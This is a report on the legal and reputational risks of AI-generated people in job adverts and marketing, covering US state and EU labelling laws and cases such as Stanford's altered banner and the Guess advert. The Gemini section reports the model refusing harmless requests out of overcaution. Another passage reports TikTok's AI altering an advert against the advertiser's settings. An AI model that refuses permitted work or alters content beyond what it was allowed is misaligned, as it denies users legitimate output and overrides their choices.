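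The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision", such as whether to hire someone. The definition excludes "advertising, marketing" and several other activities. It does not distinguish between making an advert and targeting it, so both appear to be excluded. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct the problem. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies to job adverts.

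*Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025) notes that Texas's HB 149 places most of its burdens on government bodies and very little on private employers. The law forbids using AI for "purposeful discrimination", and disparate impact alone cannot prove a violation (Fisher Phillips, *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas*, 2025). An employer that asked for pictures of white men in order to discourage Black applicants would be at risk, but one that asked for "an engineer at work" would not. A neutral prompt is therefore close to a complete defence in Texas, though it hardly matters under the ordinary-reader test. Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149)* gives the range of fines and the 60-day period for fixing curable breaches.

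### New York's label for synthetic performers

New York's synthetic performer law has been in force since 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that the disclosure duty arises when an advert contains a synthetic performer, whether or not the advert misleads anyone. Generated people therefore need labels even when the set is demographically balanced.

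It is doubtful that the law covers recruitment. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420-A* (2025), the duty falls on a person who deals in a property or service and creates an advert "respecting any such property or service". An engineering firm that advertises a vacancy is trying to buy labour, not sell its engineering services. The argument against coverage is weaker for a staffing agency, whose service is finding people work, and for a company film that promotes products and careers together. The law firm MSK quotes the sponsors' reason for the law, which was that unlabelled synthetic performers undermine people's ability to "distill fact from fiction". That concern applies equally to job adverts, but the statute's wording is narrower.

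It is also unclear whether a person in a still picture counts as a "performer". The definition requires an asset intended to look like a human performer giving an "audiovisual and/or visual performance". A generated presenter in a video clearly fits, and a still picture of a man holding a spanner might, since a visual performance is enough.

The advertiser must have "actual knowledge" that the advert contains a synthetic performer, so a company that bought an unlabelled stock picture and believed it was a photograph would not have to disclose anything. The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420* (2025), also counted the knowledge of the company's agents and employees, but the final text dropped those words. If only a freelance designer knew, the company can now reasonably argue that it did not. That argument would be much weaker if its head of marketing had typed the prompt,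 because a company can know things only through people. The draft also covered newspapers and other media that kept running an advert after written notice, but the final law exempts them.

The fines are small for one advert but could add up. If the law did cover the example campaign, and each of the 40 pictures were a separate violation, the total would be

$$\$1{,}000 + 39\times\$5{,}000 = \$196{,}000$$

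The statute doesn't specify whether a campaign is one violation or many, so this is closer to a ceiling than a forecast.

### Labels under the EU AI Act

The EU delayed its high-risk rules but not its labelling rules. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, the company that supplies the image generator (the provider) must put a machine-readable mark in each picture so that software can detect its origin. The organisation using the generator (the deployer) must tell the audience when a picture is a deepfake. The headline of PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) puts the potential penalty at 3% of turnover.

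An organisation that publishes a picture is not always the deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) tie that role to authority over how the AI is used:

| How the employer got the picture | Who has to label it, if it is a deepfake |
|---|---|
| Its own staff prompted a generator | The employer |
| An agency made the advert and decided for itself how to use AI | The agency |
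| The employer bought a finished picture from a stock library | Probably whoever generated it, not the employer |

The stock-library row is an inference from the guidelines, which exclude organisations that receive AI content but had no authority over its creation. The result is odd, because readers of a careers page see the same picture whether or not the employer had that authority.

Companies outside the EU can also be deployers if they foresee that people in the EU will see the picture, for example because they post it on a website accessible worldwide. The employer in the example campaign could not avoid the rule in Dublin by making its pictures in New York.

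The legal definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday sense of a fake video of a real person. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* summarises it as AI content that people could mistake for the real thing because it looks like an "existing person, object, place, entity or event". The Commission's draft guidelines required an appreciable though not identical resemblance to the subject, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*. On that test, a company could argue that its synthetic engineer was not a deepfake because it resembled no one in particular.

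The final guidelines make this argument harder to make. European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* reports that they extend the definition to "plausibly existing subjects" and call for closer attention to context. An obvious cartoon would not qualify, but a photorealistic image of an engineer beside a list of vacancies seems to, because readers will probably assume that he works there. A caption such as "Meet our team" would strengthen the case, since the picture would then misrepresent a real company.

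The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could give "existing" its ordinary meaning. Until it does, an employer that generates realistic people for an Irish careers page would be sensible to label them. Under Article 50, the label must be clear and appear by the time someone first sees the picture, so a sentence in the website's terms of use would not be enough. Artistic, satirical and fictional works are subject to lighter rules, but a careers page is unlikely to qualify.

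### Whether a label makes a skewed set safer

A label prevents readers from mistaking a generated image of an engineer for a photo of an employee. It also protects the employer from the embarrassment of being caught using an undisclosed generated image, which providers' machine-readable marks make more likely. Even without a label, people may recognise the faces as generated, as they usually did with the very attractive ones that Alvero and colleagues tested.

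A label is less helpful to a company facing a complaint about demographic skew. The company can no longer offer the innocent explanation that the pictures show its own engineers. Critics can count the labelled pictures without having to prove that they are generated, and the label is evidence that someone at the company knew this when it published them.

An employer might hope that the label will instead lead readers to blame the software. This depends on what they know about default output. Suppose 60% of the engineers in a city are white. A reader who assumes that the company picked faces without regard to race would expect 24 white engineers in a row with a probability of

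$$0.6^{24}\approx 0.000005$$

or about one in 210,000, and would reasonably suspect a preference. A reader who knows that the generator draws white people 96% of the time would put the probability at about 38% and see little evidence of one. The label reduces suspicion only in the better-informed reader, and most applicants have probably never read an audit of an image generator.

No experiment seems to have tested how job applicants react to such a label. The closest evidence is Gartner's finding that many consumers prefer brands that avoid generative AI, which suggests that a label has some cost whoever the picture shows. Finding out whether labels make skew worse would require four versions of a careers page: skewed or mixed pictures, each with and without labels. If $A$ is the average rating of the employer's attractiveness, the result to look at is

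$$(A_{\text{skewed, label}}-A_{\text{skewed, no label}})-(A_{\text{mixed, label}}-A_{\text{mixed, no label}})$$

A negative number would mean that labels hurt a skewed page more than they hurt a mixed one. This result seems more likely, at least among applicants whom the skewed pictures leave out. Where the law requires a label, the employer can't leave it off but can fix the pictures before labelling them.

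### Federal efforts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an Act of Congress, but federal pressure on the states has continued. The title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) indicates that even Colorado's narrower replacement law did not satisfy the commission.

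The dispute over Colorado matters little for generated images, because the new law does not cover advertising. In Illinois, a federal override could remove the AI clause and its notice duty, but the older ban on discriminatory recruitment would probably survive because it applies with or without AI. California's rule against expressing a preference would probably survive for the same reason. In his signing statement for HB 149, reproduced with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the governor of Texas told state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law ends up prohibiting state enforcement.

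Of the state duties discussed here, New York's label is the most vulnerable to a federal override, since it exists only because of AI. But the argument about truthful outputs fits it badly, because the law doesn't make anyone change a picture, and a picture of an engineer who doesn't exist is hard to call truthful. A New York retailer that left off the one-line label in the hope of an override would risk up to $5,000 per advert.

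## Correcting the skew: chosen diversity, fabricated diversity and claims of reverse discrimination

A generator's default output is skewed partly because the prompt leaves out race, sex and age, so the obvious correction is to put them in. An employer might ask for a Black woman of fifty at a workbench. It might instead edit a photograph it already has, or choose pictures that make the company look more mixed than it is. Critics often condemn all of these as fake diversity, but they mislead different people and raise different legal questions:

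| What the organisation does | What is false | Who has a grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for a varied cast of synthetic people | Nothing, unless viewers take them for staff | Nobody obvious |
| Alters real people in a photograph | Who was there, or what they look like | The people altered or removed |
| Shows its workforce as more diverse than it is (fabricated diversity) | The make-up of the organisation | People who rely on the pictures |

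A company can fabricate diversity without software. If its only two Black engineers appear in every photograph on its careers page, the page is misleading even though each photograph is genuine.

### Stanford's banner

The photograph in the Stanford case showed three students at a Lunar New Year dinner in 2024, and the university had already used it unaltered in promotional material. The university's housing and dining department then edited it with generative AI and put the result on a banner in a student housing centre. Xu (2026), in *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy*, reports that the edit added Stanford clothing, slimmed two of the students' faces and replaced the third student, a Hispanic man named Billy Ramirez, with a Black woman.

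A friend sent Ramirez the banner and the original picture, and his post about it spread quickly on Fizz, an anonymous campus app. On 21 September 2026 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published both pictures. Ramirez told Molloy (2026), in *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising*, that he found the edit hilarious at first but then felt "silenced and erased from a representation that was supposed to include me". The New York Times covered the story the next day, and CNN and Fox News also reported it.

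Stanford confirmed the edit within two days of the Review's article. The university said that altering the image and failing to disclose the change both broke its policy, which prohibits using AI to produce or alter images of Stanford people. It removed the banners and promised more staff training and a proper review of its materials.

The other two students then published an open letter, described in *‘The Other Two’ students in AI photo controversy speak out* (Xu, 2026). The changes to their ethnic features and comments online had embarrassed them, and they asked the newspaper not to name them because people were harassing them. They wanted a public apology, an investigation and a promise that Stanford would not generate images of students. Both student legislatures unanimously backed the call for an investigation and an apology, according to *GSC votes unanimously for University to investigate,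 apologize after AI photo controversy* (Dunne, 2026). They also asked the university to find out whether anyone had altered other pictures of students.

The banner angered people with opposing views on diversity. The Review treated it as evidence of the university's "ideological and racial preferences". The two students complained that universities use Black students for marketing without supporting them, and pointed to falling enrolment. Black students made up 5.8% of Stanford's class of 2029, down from 7% the year before, and Hispanic students 12.4%, down from 15%.

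Even at the lower figure, a picture of three students that includes a Black woman is not implausible. A random group of three from that class would include at least one Black student about 16% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.058)^3\approx 0.16$$

The banner was therefore mildly misleading about the student body as a whole, but much harder to defend as a photograph of three particular people, because one of them did not exist.

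A month later, the public still did not know who had requested or approved the edit, as Gupta (2026) pointed out in *What the AI-altered banner should teach us*, published in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily. He compared the edit with two earlier cases. In 2000 the University of Wisconsin–Madison admitted inserting a student of colour into a crowd on its admissions booklet. It apologised to the student and reprinted the booklet. In 2025 police in Westbrook, Maine, used ChatGPT to add their department's patch to a photograph of seized drugs, and the tool also distorted the packaging and removed some items.

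Stanford's edit could resemble either case. Somebody may have asked for a Black woman, or may have asked only for Stanford sweatshirts and not noticed that one student's race and sex had changed. Anyone who approved the banner without seeing the original would have been unlikely to notice the change.

In October Stanford made the opposite mistake. Members of its marching band found a generated picture of an all-white, all-male band on the website for a campus building project. The figures wore red blazers and fedoras, much like the Stanford band's own uniform, and several members thought they recognised real colleagues among them. *Stanford removes all-white, all-male AI-generated depiction of marching band from website* (Xu, 2026) reports that the band's leaders complained by email on a Monday evening and that the university replaced the picture shortly afterwards. A spokeswoman defended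 it as a standard architectural illustration that was not meant to show the band.

In both cases Stanford already had genuine photographs it could have used. Some universities now require them. Boise State University's *No AI-generated or stock images allowed in university marketing* (2026) bans both kinds of picture. Including stock photographs makes sense if the aim is accuracy, since a picture of strangers also misrepresents a campus. The University of Alabama's *Guidelines for Appropriate Use of AI Generated Media* prohibit staff from using AI to add, remove or move people in a photograph in ways that distort the facts.

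Ramirez, who was removed from the advert, lost the most but may have no legal claim, because laws on the commercial use of someone's likeness protect people who appear in an advert. Zachary Henderson, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026), doubted that Ramirez had any recourse, but thought the other two students could ask what they had consented to.

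### Gemini and correction inside the generator

Google tried to correct the skew for every user at once. In February 2024 it gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people, and it had tuned the system to show a range of people when a prompt didn't specify their appearance. Someone who asked for football players, for example, would probably not want them all to be of one ethnicity.

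Users soon found prompts for which racial diversity was wrong. Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian, and America's founding fathers as a racially diverse group. On 22 February Google suspended all generation of images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior executive responsible, explained that the tuning to show a range of people had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show one. The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August, with a newer model.

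The failure does not show that varied pictures are inaccurate in general, because a prompt about the engineer a company hopes to hire next year has no factual answer, unlike one about soldiers in 1943. Recruitment material can also depict the past, and a generated scene of "our founders in 1985" would be false if it gave them the wrong race or sex, however good the intention.

Users also could not easily tell what the system had added to their prompts. An employer could have published a balanced set of pictures without anyone at the company having thought about balance, and a later version of the software could have removed that balance without telling users. In Balestri's audit two years later, one of Google's models generated mostly white people. An employer that wants a particular mix therefore has to check the pictures it gets.

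### Levi's and the models who might have been hired

In March 2023 the jeans company Levi Strauss announced a trial of synthetic models made by Lalaland.ai, a Dutch firm. The Levi's website usually showed each product on one person. With synthetic models, the company could show the same jeans on more body sizes, ages and skin colours, which it presented partly as a way to increase diversity.

The plan has some merit. An accurate simulation would show a shopper how jeans look on someone her size, and photographing every product on a dozen people is expensive. She would also have little reason to assume that the models worked for Levi's.

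Critics objected that Levi's could have hired models from the groups it wanted to show. Within a week, the company added a note to its announcement, saying that it did not see the trial as a way to advance diversity or as a substitute for real action on its diversity goals, and that it was not cutting back its plans for photo shoots with live models.

The criticism applies to recruitment too, though less directly. A company that uses a synthetic Black model may avoid paying a real one. But a small employer was probably never going to hire a model for its careers page, and its realistic alternatives are a stock photograph, a picture of its own staff or no people at all.

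### How people react to exaggerated diversity

Researchers have studied the suspicion that such pictures can cause, though not with generated faces. In *Show Don't Tell*, Wilton, Bell and colleagues (2020) use the term "diversity dishonesty" for the belief that an organisation is inflating its diversity. They ran four studies with 871 participants in total.

In one study, 249 Black and Latino full-time workers rated how far their own employer exaggerated its diversity. Those who perceived more exaggeration tended to report more concern about fitting in, being themselves and performing well, even after the analysis controlled for their other views on diversity at work. The survey cannot establish that the exaggeration caused the concern, because people who are unhappy at work for other reasons may also trust the company's publicity less.

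In the other three studies, Black participants saw promotional material from an invented company. The researchers varied whether the company expressed a commitment to diversity and, separately, the evidence about what the company was really like. That evidence was the racial mix of its staff in two experiments and word-of-mouth accounts of its diversity climate in the third.

Wilton and colleagues found that participants' expectations depended on evidence of who worked at a company, not on its promise to value diversity. The promise neither reassured people whatever the evidence nor backfired when the evidence contradicted it, both of which the researchers had considered possible. A company with an all-white staff would therefore gain little from declaring that it values diversity, at least among people who can see who works there.

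A picture is hard to classify in these terms because the company uses it to make a claim, but applicants may treat it as evidence, since a photograph seems to show who works there. A fabricated picture could therefore be more persuasive than a written promise until an applicant arrives for an interview and sees the office. The experiments did not test how applicants react to that discovery. Most applicants also cannot check a company's diversity in advance. Wilton and colleagues cite 2017 figures showing that 87% of Fortune 500 companies had a web page on their commitment to diversity, but only 3% of those published the demographics of their staff.

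A field experiment by Leibbrandt and List (2018) measured real applications, which very few studies in this area do. Across ten American cities, members of racial minorities were up to 30% less likely to apply for a job when the advert contained an equal-opportunity statement, particularly in mostly white cities. Leibbrandt and List suspected that people feared being token hires. This complicates the advice to put such a statement beside a skewed picture, because it may help the employer legally while discouraging some of the people it is meant to welcome.

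The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) published a summary of the Wilton research. It concludes that public commitments can help to recruit minority staff, but that creating a workplace where they can thrive matters more.

### When false diversity is legally deceptive

Under American federal consumer law, an advert is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer does. Implied claims count, so a picture alone can make an advert deceptive.

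A varied cast of generated models in a clothing advert would hardly ever meet this test, because shoppers don't assume that the models work for the manufacturer when they buy the clothes. But a company that shows the same faces under the heading "Meet our team" is claiming that these people work there. That claim may well be material, since Avery found that visible diversity can make a company more attractive to Black viewers. A company that cites such research to justify its pictures would find it awkward to argue later that viewers don't rely on them.

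The Federal Trade Commission applied the rule to recruitment in 2017, when Uber agreed to pay $20 million over allegations that it had exaggerated what its drivers could earn. But an hourly wage is precise and matters to every driver, whereas a company accused of fabricated diversity could reply that its pictures meant only that everyone was welcome. That defence would be strong for an ordinary illustration but weak for a page of invented employees with names and job titles.

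The commission has little power over non-profit universities, so a case like Stanford's would depend mainly on state law. The University of Louisville's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Content Policy* lists complying with consumer protection law and not misrepresenting campus life among its purposes.

European consumer law is a worse fit for job adverts. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids presentation that deceives the average consumer and is likely to change a purchasing decision. The deception can concern the seller's attributes, which might include the make-up of its staff or clientele. But the directive protects people as buyers, not as job applicants. A private college in Dublin that invented a diverse student body for its prospectus would therefore be at much greater risk than an engineering firm that did the same with its staff in a job advert.

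An applicant who gave up a good job because of the pictures on a careers page could bring an ordinary claim for misrepresentation. She would have to prove that she relied on the pictures and lost money by doing so, and the employer would dispute her reliance because she had presumably met some of her future colleagues at the interview. The labels that some AI laws require would not settle the matter, since they disclose that a person is synthetic but not whether the company's workforce resembles the picture.

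### Ames and the federal position on diversity programmes

American employers also worry about being accused of discriminating against white people or men by correcting the skew in their images. People often call this reverse discrimination, but Title VII protects every race and both sexes in the same terms.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* in June 2025. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion in favour of a lesbian and then given her existing job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority, a requirement they applied only to majority-group plaintiffs. The Supreme Court unanimously abolished that requirement and sent the case back without deciding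 whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

Three months earlier the EEOC had published guidance on diversity programmes. It says that a programme may be unlawful if it leads an employer to make a job decision even partly because of race or sex, and that an interest in diversity does not excuse the decision. Its examples include access to interviews, internships, training and mentoring, all of which an employer gives to some real people and withholds from others.

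The EEOC's enforcement has concerned similar opportunities. In February 2026 it asked a court to make Nike hand over records for an investigation into alleged discrimination against white workers. That month it also sued Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast, a bottling company, for allegedly excluding men from a networking event for women.

No American case appears to have been decided on a claim that an employer discriminated against white people or men by choosing more diverse advertising pictures. The nearest thing to a formal complaint comes from Stanford, where the two students whose faces were altered filed what the Daily called a Title VI report for discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Stanford has its own Title VI process (Stanford University, 2024), so the report may have been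 internal rather than a complaint to the government. The students were also complaining about what had happened to their own faces, and did not claim that choosing a Black woman had disadvantaged white students.

### Is it suspect to name a race in a prompt?

A lawyer challenging a corrected campaign would have reasonable grounds. Title VII has no exception for good motives, and job adverts are part of recruitment. A saved prompt asking for "a Black woman engineer" is written evidence that the employer was thinking about race while recruiting, which claimants seldom get. If pictures of white men can indicate a preference, pictures that exclude them can too, and since *Ames* a court cannot require more evidence from a white claimant than from a minority claimant.

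The choice of face may also affect who sees the advert, as Kaplan and colleagues found on Facebook. An employer that picked a Black face to reach more Black users would be using race to influence its audience. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money that a similar practice, aiming recruitment at particular places or institutions mainly because of their racial make-up, could be unlawful.

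The employer has the stronger argument. Title VII's main prohibition concerns hiring, dismissal, pay and other conditions of work, so it does not protect a fictional engineer in a generated image. Nobody applied to be the person in the picture, so the employer did not reject anyone by choosing her race. In *Ragin*, the Second Circuit did not treat the deliberate inclusion of Black models as a quota. The advertising clause depends on the message readers receive, and they would naturally understand a mixed set of images to mean that anyone may apply.

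This reply covers inclusion but not exclusion. Suppose that white men make up half of a city's engineers and that an employer corrects its set of 24 so zealously that none of them is a white man. The chance of that happening at random is

$$0.5^{24}\approx 0.00000006$$

or about one in 17 million. A white man who noticed could draw the same inference that a Black woman could have drawn from the original set. A prompt that said "no white men" would make matters considerably worse.

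Pictures corrected for demographic skew could also become evidence in a hiring dispute, as Abercrombie's posters did. A spreadsheet that sets a target of 50% women for the pictures is fairly harmless by itself. But if the same manager had set the same target for new hires, a rejected man's lawyer would show the jury both targets as evidence of sex discrimination.

### Hiring real models by race

The employer's best argument, that generated images deny nobody a job, fails when the people in the pictures are real. A casting call for "a Black woman in her thirties" closes a paid job to everyone else, and Title VII never accepts race as a genuine job requirement, even for models.

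Many human models work freelance, so Title VII does not cover them. They are still protected by 42 U.S.C. 1981, an 1866 law that forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. It is not a defence that the discrimination was commercially useful. In *Ferrill v. Parker Group* (1999), a federal appeals court held a telemarketing firm liable for assigning Black staff to call Black voters and white staff to call white voters, even though the firm had acted without hostility.

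The First Amendment gives some protection to casting decisions in entertainment. In *Claybrook v. American Broadcasting Companies* (2012), a federal court in Tennessee relied on it to dismiss a claim by two Black men who had tried out for the television series The Bachelor. Advertisers can't rely on it to the same extent, because it protects commercial speech less than television programmes.

Advertisers routinely cast by appearance, and lawsuits over it are rare. A model may well not know why she lost a job, and may worry that suing would make it harder to get the next one. Still, the law gives companies a slightly perverse incentive, because specifying race is riskier when it gives a Black model paid work than when it produces a synthetic model for almost nothing. An employer using real people can reduce the risk by inviting models of every background to a casting, or by asking all its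 staff for volunteers and choosing without a rule about race.

### Redrawing the example campaign

The employer in the example campaign has 24 pictures of engineers and managers to redraw and must decide how many should show women. In the invented engineering firm's figures, women make up 12% of the workforce and 28% of local applicants. Using those figures, the employer would show women in about three pictures to match the workforce, about seven to match the applicants, or twelve for equal shares.

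Seven seems the most defensible for a recruitment campaign, because it reflects the people who might realistically take the jobs. Twelve would be acceptable for obvious illustrations but would look like fabricated diversity under the heading "Our engineers". Three would be accurate under that heading, though a photograph of the real engineers would be better.

Race and age need the same treatment, and the new set should still include some white men under forty. The employer can specify a varied cast for the whole set and record the benchmark it used, which would be easier to explain to the EEOC than prompts that exclude people. It also has to redraw the 16 cleaners and receptionists. If nearly all of them remain women or people with darker skin, the campaign will still imply that these groups belong in the lower-paid jobs, even if a few of the engineers are changed.

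## Reputational harm: what has happened and what it cost

Reputational harm is a change in what customers, applicants, staff or investors do because they think less of an organisation. Customers might buy from a rival, or engineers might apply elsewhere. A burst of criticism may lead to such a change, but either can happen without the other. Many people who comment on an advert were never going to buy the product, and someone put off by a careers page usually leaves without complaining.

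Five kinds of evidence could show that harm has occurred:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Customers bought less | Prices, seasons and rivals also affect sales |
| Job applications | Fewer people applied, or a different mix | Companies rarely publish the figures |
| Share price | Investors expect a loss | Other news moves the price at the same time |
| Surveys | Opinions changed | People may not act on their opinions |
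| A withdrawn campaign | Managers feared the cost of continuing | It does not show what the public did |

News coverage of a backlash tends to report the number of views, comments and calls for a boycott. These measure attention, which can hurt a company, make no difference or even help it.

### The Labor Department's posters

The clearest case of skewed recruitment images comes from the US Department of Labor, which posted about two dozen poster-style images on social media in the second half of 2025. Most promoted apprenticeships or the department's crackdown on misuse of the H-1B visa, which lets companies hire foreign workers temporarily. The Washington Post's *Labor Department social media campaign depicts a White male workforce* (2025) describes broad-shouldered white men, most of them blond, in front of factories and construction equipment, with slogans such as "Build Your Homeland's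 Future!" Only one poster included a man who was not white. A year earlier, the department's posts had shown a wide mix of workers.

White non-Hispanic men make up about a third of the American workforce. If they appeared in 20 of 24 posters, which would fit the Post's phrase "a vast majority", they would be overrepresented by about 50 percentage points. The gap would be smaller in a comparison with construction and factory workers, who are more often men.

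Many of the images were apparently AI-generated. Experts consulted by the Post could not prove this, but they pointed to a warped outline of the United States, a mangled crane and squashed stars on a flag. The Daily Beast found that the department had already illustrated a web page in August 2025 with a stock picture of a welder that Adobe's site labelled "Generated with AI". A department spokeswoman did not directly answer the Post's question about AI. She accused the newspaper of "manufacturing outrage that doesn't exist" and said it was absurd to turn posts celebrating American workers into a story about race.

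Critics thought the message was deliberate. Judy Conti of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, called it "a loud trumpet blaring" that white men supporting their wives and children were worthy of good jobs. Mark Krikorian, whose research group favours tighter limits on immigration, praised the campaign as an attempt to recover a sense of national solidarity. An anonymous employee told the Post that the public affairs office pushed the campaign further after White House officials approved of an early post. This suggests that the office was pleased with the campaign, but it does not establish that anyone asked for the images to show white men.

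The department at least accepted this pattern, even if nobody typed a race into a prompt. Some of the images were old paintings and adverts, including a tyre company's 1940s drawing of a white family, and somebody at the department must have picked those. Somebody also kept posting while the pattern built up over several months. A generator could still have produced much of the pattern from neutral prompts. The OpenAI model that Gupta and Brown tested drew only men as construction workers, and asking for a 1940s-style poster might well make white faces more likely too.

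The posts drew thousands of comments, according to Denver7's *US Department of Labor's 'Americans First' social media campaign draws criticism*. Many commenters objected that the department had used AI instead of hiring artists, while others asked whether the campaign meant all Americans "or just certain ones". The Latin Times reported that the president of a painters' union accused the department of imitating "far-right and fascist imagery". In February 2026, members of Congress condemned the Labor and Homeland Security departments' posts in a letter to both departments, published by the Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi (2026).

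None of this shows harm to the Labor Department. Mediaite's *Trump’s DHS Hires Social Media Whiz Who Is Raising Concerns* describes a surge of attention to the department's accounts, which had nearly 650,000 followers on X by February 2026. The posts had worried colleagues at the department, but the aide behind them had just moved to the larger Homeland Security Department to help run its social media.

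A public body has no sales to lose, so the most useful evidence of reputational harm would be the number of applications for apprenticeships. But the total could be misleading, because a rise among white men could offset a fall among everyone else.

### Guess in Vogue

The best-known commercial case is a two-page advert for the clothing company Guess in the August 2025 issue of Vogue. It showed a flawless blonde woman, identified in a small disclaimer as AI-generated, according to Digital Watch's *Guess AI model sparks fashion world debate*. CNN reported that a TikTok video about the advert drew more than 2.7 million views and that several people called for a boycott of Guess and Vogue. Guess did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

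Seraphinne Vallora, the agency that made the model, told the BBC that it had prepared ten draft models and that Guess's co-founder Paul Marciano had chosen a blonde and a brunette, so the model's appearance was not default output. POCIT's *Vogue’s AI Model Is A Sign Of The Times* (2025) quotes the agency's explanation for the lack of darker-skinned women in its work: it had posted images of them on Instagram, but "we don't get any traction or likes".

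The likes are weak evidence about what sells clothes, because they came from people who saw the agency's own account, not from Guess's customers. An agency that mostly posts pictures of blonde women also tends to attract followers who like them, which makes the next test less fair.

Guess's sales show no clear effect from the advert. Its revenue rose 7% in the quarter that ended on 1 November 2025. In its Americas retail business, revenue fell 2% and comparable sales fell 3%, according to *Guess? beats expectations as revenue rises 7% in third quarter* (2025). But that weakness seems to have started before the advert, because Guess's chief executive described "continued softness" in the business and said that same-store sales had improved since the previous quarter (Guess, 2025).

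A moderate boycott would not have been visible in these figures anyway. Suppose that one in every hundred views of the TikTok video came from a different Guess customer, and that each of them withheld $100 of spending. The loss would be

$$2{,}700{,}000\times0.01\times\$100=\$2.7\text{ million}$$

Guess takes in roughly $3 billion a year, so this is less than 0.4% of a normal quarter's revenue and much smaller than the ordinary variation between quarters.

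Its share price doesn't help measure the reputational cost either. On 20 August 2025 the company announced an agreement under which public shareholders would receive $16.75 a share in cash. After that, the price depended mainly on whether the deal would close.

Dezeen reported that the same campaign also ran in Elle, Grazia, Harper's Bazaar, the Financial Times and Guess's own shops. The public argument still centred on Vogue. A company can therefore publish a picture widely without much trouble until one prominent placement or popular video about it attracts attention.

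### Altered people and deliberate stereotypes

In other cases, people objected to what AI had done to a particular person or character. In February 2026 the games publisher Finji said that TikTok had altered its adverts without permission. One showed June, the Black heroine of its game Usual June, with a bikini bottom and impossibly large hips. Kotaku reports that Finji had switched off TikTok's generative AI options. TikTok's support staff first said they saw no sign of AI, then stopped disputing the complaint. They said the campaign had used an advert format that advertisers might not be able to opt out of.

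Finji's chief executive, Rebekah Saltsman, said she had spent more than a decade building the company's reputation. That reputation may have protected the company, because worried viewers alerted Finji to the adverts. A company with less loyal fans might have learned about them from a newspaper.

The Australian menswear brand Peter Jackson used AI to change the appearance of Elii Emeghebo, a Nigerian-Australian model. He passed one of its Sydney shops and saw what he called his "white twin", with lighter skin and eyes and a reshaped nose. *Australian Model Accuses Brand Of Using AI To "Whitewash" His Image* (Katsha, 2026) reports that the brand admits using AI to change his appearance but rejects any suggestion of intentional racial discrimination. Emeghebo is pursuing a complaint at the Australian Human Rights Commission and says the company should have paid him for the image. He noticed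 the picture about two years before the July 2026 coverage, so an organisation can't assume that an old picture is safe because nobody has complained.

The supplement company Resilia is the best example of offensive advertising with no obvious penalty. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, CNN, October 2026) describes the company's AI-made cartoons about a secret of long life known to rich Jewish families, and about "loud" Italians and Greeks who eat constantly on a cruise. Resilia had launched more than 8,000 adverts on Google's services in a year and a half and was Amazon's top seller of oregano supplements.

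The ranking shows that offensive adverts and strong sales can go together, but not that the stereotypes sold the product. A company that runs 8,000 adverts might sell a lot of oregano with any story. Resilia may have less to lose than an employer, because a shopper can buy a bottle of capsules on Amazon without seeing the adverts or thinking about the company.

### Four complaints that arrive together

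Public criticism of generated people usually combines four complaints. They have different remedies, so an organisation that answers the wrong one may satisfy nobody:

| Complaint | Would using photographs answer it? | Would a more varied generated cast answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of AI as such | Yes | No |
| Lost work for models and photographers | Yes, if the company commissions them | No |
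| Unreal beauty | Partly, since photographers also retouch | Only if looks vary too |
| Demographic skew | Only if the cast is varied | Yes |

Some campaigns attract the first two complaints without the last. Gucci faced a backlash in February 2026 over generated adverts. A more diverse generated cast would not have addressed the objections described in City AM's *Gucci sparks backlash with AI-generated ads ahead of fashion week*, which were about luxury brands replacing photographers, models and make-up artists with AI.

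The Guess advert drew all four. In a TikTok comment that received more than 67,700 likes, one user said plenty of people are looking for modelling work. Another commenter objected that women would now have to compare themselves with women who do not exist. A TikTok user quoted by ABC News said, "This doesn't make me want to buy anything." None of these reactions depended on the model being blonde, so the 2.7 million views don't measure anger about demographic skew.

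POCIT, a publication about people of colour in technology, argues that dark-skinned models already struggle to find work and that generated models make it harder for Black women to be seen. It also objects to generated Black models, because brands can profit from Black aesthetics without paying Black people. Guess could therefore have corrected the skew in its generated models and still faced this criticism, much as Levi's did.

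To isolate the effect of skew, a study would need to compare two sets of generated pictures that differ only in who appears, with equal attractiveness and equal openness about the use of AI. Gartner's survey on brands and generative AI covered the technology, not who the pictures showed. Avery's older experiments come closer because they did not involve AI or lost work, but they measured attraction to an employer rather than public anger or sales.

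### Measured effects on sales and share prices

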